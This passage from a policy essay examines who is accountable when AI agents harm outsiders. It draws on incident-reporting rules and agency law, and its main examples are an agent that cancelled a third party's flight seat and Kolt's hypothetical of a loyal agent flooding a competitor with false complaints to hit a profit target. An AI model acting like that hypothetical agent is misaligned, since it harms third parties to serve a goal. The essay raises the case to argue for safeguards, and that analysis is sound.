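Governments could require such reports, as American regulators do for robotaxi crashes. The deadlines could follow European data protection law, which usually gives a company 72 hours after discovering a breach of personal data to tell the regulator. The company must also tell the people affected without undue delay if they face a high risk. But under a similar rule, Philadelphia's police would have received the warning only a week or two earlier, because the deadline would have started when Anthropic learned of the tip, and most of the 81 days had passed by then.

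Incident reports inform regulators and the public, and help regulators decide whom to penalise. They do much less for discussion, and a report to a regulator doesn't help the sister unless somebody also tells her. Publishing details creates privacy and security risks. Naming the murder victim could distress the family further, and describing a website's weakness could help someone else attack it. Companies could give the regulator the full details in confidence and publish the number of incidents, their causes and the number of runs or actions they checked.

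### Borrowing from the law of agency

People have acted through brokers, employees and other human agents for centuries, so the law already has rules about who is accountable to outsiders. Kolt applies these rules to AI. In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of a *principal* and under the principal's control.

*Apparent authority*, one of the main rules protecting outsiders, would work against the sister. Under this rule, a principal has to accept what an agent did if the principal gave the other side good reason to think the agent had permission. This would protect the airline, which received a cancellation from the brother's account and had no reason to doubt it. It would not protect the sister, because she never dealt with the agent.

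The rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs suits her better. If a courier carelessly knocks someone down while making a delivery, the employer generally has to pay, even if it chose and trained the courier well. Applying this rule to AI agents would narrow the responsibility gap and cover people who, unlike Jake Moffatt, were never the company's customers.

The rule would need some changes first. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents. An employer pays only if the employee did something legally wrong, so courts would have to decide what counts as carelessness by software, perhaps by asking whether a human assistant who did the same thing would have been careless. Negligence law also often doesn't compensate purely financial losses,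 such as the price of a new ticket to Lisbon.

It is also unclear who the employer would be. The brother chose the task, but the supplier designed the agent, has the log and can prevent the same mistake with other passengers. When a business uses an agent, the business should be accountable first, as it should for other AI systems. When the user is a private individual, the supplier is usually better placed to be accountable. The supplier could still recover money from a customer who deliberately misused the agent.

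Agency law also requires agents to be loyal to their principals, and that loyalty can harm other people. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A very loyal agent might flood a competitor with false complaints. A human assistant would have a reason to refuse, because they could be personally liable, but an AI agent has no money to lose. Mark Riedl and Deven Desai, whose work Shi and DiFranzo cite, argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to both loyalty and third parties.

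These rules mainly serve the sanction right, and they reduce privacy relatively little. A court can order a supplier to name its customer in a particular dispute, so websites don't need to know in advance whom every agent works for. But the sister can go to court only if she finds out that an agent cancelled her seat, and agency law does not require anyone to tell her.
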